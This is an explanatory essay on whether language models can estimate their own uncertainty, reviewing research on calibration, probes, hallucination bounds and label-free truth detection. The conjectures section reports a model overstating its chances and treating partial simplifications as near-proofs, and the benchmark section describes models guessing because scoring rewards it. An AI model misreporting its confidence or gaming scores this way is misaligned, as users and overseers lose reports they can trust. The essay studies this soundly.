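Even a good assumption about answers doesn't by itself provide a good estimate of uncertainty. That also requires knowing how often the simplest rule fails in new conditions. A network can't learn this failure rate by training in one forest, because the training includes no examples of classifiers being moved to another. Someone else might have records of such moves. If the simplest rule had held up in 170 of 200 earlier moves to new forests, the team could give it an 85% chance of holding up in the next one. This estimate wouldn't require knowing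 which features matter, but it would assume that the next move resembles the earlier ones. The 85% would also apply to moves in general rather than to the mushroom in the picker's hand.

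## Do large language models know when they do not know?

Large language models may have the kind of record that the mushroom team lacks. They learn to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which includes field guides, reports of poisonings and accounts of rules that failed in new places. The text also mentions most features that people have named. If a picker describes a red mushroom without spots, the model's answer is based on much more than one pine forest. The model may even have learned that some toxins cannot be seen in a photograph.

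This makes language models the hardest test of the strong sceptical claim that no useful uncertainty estimate is available in practice. Outside knowledge may make up for what the training labels do not settle, and language models have more of it than any other system.

### Four ways to read a model's confidence

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. If a user asks whether a mushroom is (A) edible or (B) poisonous, the probability of "B" is one measure of the model's confidence that it is poisonous. This measure is harder to interpret in free text, because synonyms such as "deadly" and "fatal" split the probability between them. Companies also often withhold token probabilities from users of commercial models.

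Users can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model, but *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the number may partly reflect the wording of the request.

A third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If the model names the same species in eight of ten attempts, its confidence is 80%. A model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain, like an ensemble whose members all rely on colour.

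Finally, researchers can train a probe, usually a linear classifier, to predict whether the answer is right from the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally). This normally requires examples with known answers.

### Early results

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained large language models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. According to the summary in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024), the predictions remained accurate on questions unlike those used in training, larger models did better on such questions, and confidence tended to rise when the prompt contained relevant hints. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining, but less so after the reinforcement learning that followed.

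Ahdritz and colleagues wanted to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Only one word correctly completes "Vänern is the largest lake in", so uncertainty about it is epistemic, whereas "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, so uncertainty about the next word is largely aleatoric. They used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. In existing text, they found tokens about which a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters was moderately uncertain. They then trained a probe on that model's activations to predict whether a model with 65 billion parameters would be almost certain of the next token or about as uncertain as the smaller one.

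The probe had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for a threshold on the small model's own uncertainty. In a similar experiment with a 30-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on Wikipedia articles reached 0.82 on computer code and 0.79 on proceedings of the European Parliament. The activations therefore contain information about the model's ignorance that is missing from its overall uncertainty. But code and parliamentary debates were new only to the probe, since language models train on plenty of both. The labels also came from the larger model, so uncertainty about a fact that neither model had learned would be labelled aleatoric.

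### Exam questions and unknowable questions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested the stated confidence of 15 models released in 2025 and 2026 on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% gets an average of 0.1875, and lower scores are better.

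Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367.

A quarter of the questions were unknowable without direct access to some object or event, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The models tended to give their answers to these questions a confidence of 25%, and were right more often than that. Even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident here, although it was badly overconfident on questions about physical space and the exact wording of books. This is good evidence against the strong version of the claim, because the models gave suitably low confidence to answers they could not have learned. These questions are a fairly easy test, though, because their wording makes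 it clear that the answers are obscure.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) found much larger gaps between confidence and accuracy on chemistry questions. Several of the 12 models tested were right 56–72% of the time, but their average confidence was 99–100%. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy and average confidence were both 83.8%. A much smaller model trained for calibration reached 80.6% accuracy with an average confidence of 77%, so good calibration doesn't seem to require an enormous model.

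### Problems that nobody had solved

A harder test is a task for which no text contains the answer. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model estimated its probability of settling each one, then attempted them all. Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated, and used a proof checker to verify the solutions to the rest. A few of those proofs assume some geometric facts without proving them.

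| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's stated probabilities implied about 54 solutions, but it found 9. It often treated a plausible way of simplifying a problem as if it were a nearly complete proof. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 50%. Someone who knew in advance that about a tenth of the problems would be solved, and gave each a 10% chance, would have scored 0.093.

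The model's estimates were informative but not valid, so their ranking was more useful than their values. They distinguished solved problems from unsolved ones with an AUROC of 0.71, but the model solved only 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use these results to rescale the model's estimates for the next hundred conjectures, but only by assuming that those conjectures resemble these.

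The way Khaitan and colleagues chose the problems probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because a model that overrates some problems and underrates others will list the overrated ones as promising and leave out the underrated ones. The nine successes are also a small sample, and several used the same argument.

### Facts that appear only once

Theorists have tried to establish how much error is unavoidable, concentrating on hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers a model that has only been pretrained and facts that follow no rule. For example, suppose the training text contains a million notes such as "Anna found a morel by the mill on 3 May", and 20% of them report a find that appears nowhere else in the text.

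The Good–Turing estimate is that about 20% of future notes will report finds missing from the training text. A model that matches the frequencies of real text must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to unseen finds. It can't distinguish the true unseen finds from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to finds that never happened.

Let $N_1$ be the number of facts that appear once among $n$ training documents, $m$ the model's miscalibration, $F$ the number of true facts of this kind, and $H$ the number of possible false ones. Kalai and Vempala prove that for any training algorithm, with probability at least 99%,

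$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \frac{N_1}{n} - m - \frac{300F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

provided that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. If the model is perfectly calibrated and there are a million false finds for every true one, at least 19.3% of the notes it generates will be false.

Calibration here concerns how often the model generates a statement, not the confidence it states when asked. A model could invent a find and then correctly give it a 1% chance of being true. The bound doesn't apply to rules such as those of arithmetic, and it is no reason to expect hallucinations about facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala don't consider hallucination inevitable, because further training can reduce it, though it makes the model less calibrated in this sense.

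### Rewards for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the bound to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They also related how often a model generates false statements to how often it misjudges whether statements are true. Suppose we use a pretrained model as a classifier, calling a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and test it on equal numbers of true statements and random false ones. If the model is calibrated and there are far more possible false statements than true ones, the model generates false statements at a rate at least about twice the classifier's error rate. For example, if the classifier misjudges 10% of the test statements, at least about 20% of the statements the model generates will be false.

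A model that always replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but its replies are uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that answers questions using a calculator and a database of answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It is useful within its range and makes no errors, so not every system that answers questions must hallucinate.

They argue that current models still guess partly because guessing earns better test scores. In nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, an answer is either right or wrong and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model with any chance of being right can only gain by guessing. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability $p$ of being right then expects to score

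$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a model that is 60% sure would lose 3 points on average by answering.

If they are right, some overconfidence is unrelated to unknown features, and better scoring could remove it. But the scoring rule only rewards a model for acting on a good estimate of $p$. It doesn't provide that estimate when the training data don't determine the answer.

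### Detecting errors from true statements alone

Another program could check the model's statements instead. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether such a detector could learn to do this from true statements alone. The detector has a list of possible worlds, each of which makes certain statements true. It receives the true statements of the actual world one at a time, in any order, and can check which statements the language model would produce. It must eventually settle on the correct answer about whether any of the model's statements are false.

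They prove that this is possible only if the detector could also eventually identify the actual world from the true statements, and for most collections of worlds it can't. Suppose there is an endless list of mushroom species, and the language model calls them all edible. In one possible world it is right, and in each of the others exactly one species is poisonous. The detector only ever sees statements that a particular species is edible.

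An adversary can keep the detector changing its mind forever:

1. The adversary holds back one species and presents the others until the detector decides that the model makes an error. The detector must eventually do so, since the missing species may be the poisonous one.
2. The adversary then presents that species as edible, and continues with others until the detector decides that the model makes no errors.
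3. The adversary repeats this with the next species that has not yet appeared.

Every species eventually appears, so the model was right, but the detector's output never settles on that answer. Karbasi and colleagues' example of sets of multiples, such as all even numbers, is a mistaken illustration of their theorem because the smallest number in such a set will eventually appear and identify it.

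Detection becomes possible for every list of worlds if experts also label false statements. The detector waits for a statement labelled "false" that the language model would produce, and every false statement eventually appears with its label. This guarantee is weak for a picker, because the wait has no limit and the detector gives no warning about the dangerous statement until an expert labels it. The theorem shows that labelled errors contain information that true statements lack, but not that a detector can generalize from old errors to new ones.

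### Looking for truth without labels

Experts can't label everything, especially if models take on questions that people can't judge, so some researchers have tried to find truth in a model's activations without labels. One method, contrast-consistent search, takes the question of whether a claim is true and adds "yes" to one copy and "no" to another. It then looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two copies confident, opposite scores. Other features can also give such scores. For example, if "yes" would affirm that a statement is left-wing, "no" would deny it, so the method may find a political feature instead of truth.

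Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They compared several label-free methods, along with probes trained on easy number comparisons in the hope that the probes would generalize to harder questions. In the first experiments, Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from 2024, had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem from the GSM8K dataset.

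When Canavan and colleagues added a remark that a professor agreed with one randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by over 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and changing the tense changed most by less than 2. They suggest that the professor's opinion is the most salient of the three features, meaning the most prominent in the model's activations.

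They found the same pattern in text they had not altered in this way. The LIAR dataset contains political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers from nearly all the methods matched political leaning better than accuracy. Only ensembles that combined many directions of variation in the activations avoided this, and they failed on another dataset. When the prompt there asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers from most methods matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexually explicit content, or better.

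Canavan and colleagues also tested whether the methods were less confident about questions with no objective answer. They mixed GSM8K solutions with contested political claims, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and used the larger Llama 3.1 70B. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims scores in between. If $G$ stands for the scores on mathematics and $X$ for an equal mixture of both kinds of score, their measure of relative confidence is

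$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}.$$

Suppose half the mathematics scores are 1 and half are −1. If every political claim scores 0, the measure is 100%. If the political scores are also split between 1 and −1, it is 50%. Every label-free or easy-to-hard method scored below 60% on this measure, although some distinguished correct from incorrect mathematics with an AUROC above 0.8. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, reports that one method treated all the politically liberal answers as correct and that some others learned to separate mathematics from politics.

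A probe trained with labels, including a target of 0.5 for the political claims, performed well. So the activations contained the necessary information, but the methods without suitable labels could not select it. The distance-based detectors for photographs had much the same problem. The models are two years old and had to answer without reasoning step by step, so newer systems may do better. Canavan and colleagues also acknowledge that mixing schoolwork with politics is an artificial test.

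### Uncertainty as a gap in features

If the right feature doesn't emerge by itself, researchers can choose it. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, do this for questions about a supplied document, such as a page from a field guide. They measure a model's uncertainty about the next token by comparing its probabilities $P$ with the true ones $P^*$:

$$-\sum_y P^*(y)\ln P(y) = H(P^*) + \mathrm{KL}(P^* \,\|\, P).$$

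The first term on the right, the entropy of the true probabilities, is the aleatoric uncertainty. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the epistemic uncertainty, which is zero only if the model's probabilities are correct. For example, if the true probabilities of two tokens are 90% and 10% but the model gives each 50%, the total uncertainty of 0.69 is about 0.33 aleatoric and 0.37 epistemic.

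Nobody knows $P^*$, so Bakman and colleagues approximate it with an ideal version of the same model, which has the same weights but a perfect prompt. They show that the epistemic uncertainty is then at most

$$2\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert h^* - h\rVert,$$

where $h$ and $h^*$ are the last-layer activations of the actual and ideal versions, and $W$ is the matrix that turns activations into scores for tokens. The difference $h^* - h$ is a sum of gaps in individual features, such as how strongly each version represents a relevant passage.

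There may be any number of these features, so Bakman and colleagues choose three that they hypothesize matter: whether the model relies on the document, understands it, and is honest. They use a small set of labelled examples to find a direction in the activations for each feature, then combine the three resulting scores. The method was substantially better than earlier methods at ranking wrong answers as more uncertain than correct ones, including on datasets other than those used to set it up.

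Here an openly stated inductive assumption worked in practice. The bound no longer applies once the other features are left out, so the score has no guarantee if an answer fails for a fourth reason. The ideal version has the same weights as the actual one, so if neither the weights nor the perfect prompt contains some fact about mushrooms, both versions may give the same wrong answer, and the gap between them will be zero. Bakman and colleagues chose a setting where this matters less, because the document is supposed to contain the answer.

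### Questions that leave something out

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that a single uncertainty number, or even separate numbers for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, poorly suits agents that hold conversations. Researchers don't agree on what the numbers mean. Suppose a system has narrowed the possible rules to two, and one gives a mushroom a 100% chance of being poisonous while the other gives it 0%. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if we measure it by how much the rules disagree, but close to its minimum if we measure it by how many rules remain. If we measure it by distance from the training data, it depends on how many similar mushrooms the system has seen.

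The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also unstable in a conversation. Suppose a mushroom picker asks only "Can I eat this red mushroom?", leaving out the species, the place and whether she plans to cook it. The uncertainty looks aleatoric because more training would not reveal what is in her basket, but an agent can reduce it by asking her. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore want agents to recognize underspecified requests and ask follow-up questions. If doubts remain, the agent should explain which possibilities are left and what information would help decide between them.

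A language model could learn a lot about the mushrooms in the earlier examples by asking the picker a few questions. Field guides discuss gills, smells and nearby trees, so the model can ask about all of them, including those that a photograph or a narrowly trained classifier would miss. But neither the model nor the picker has any particular reason to bring up a feature that no text has ever connected with poison.
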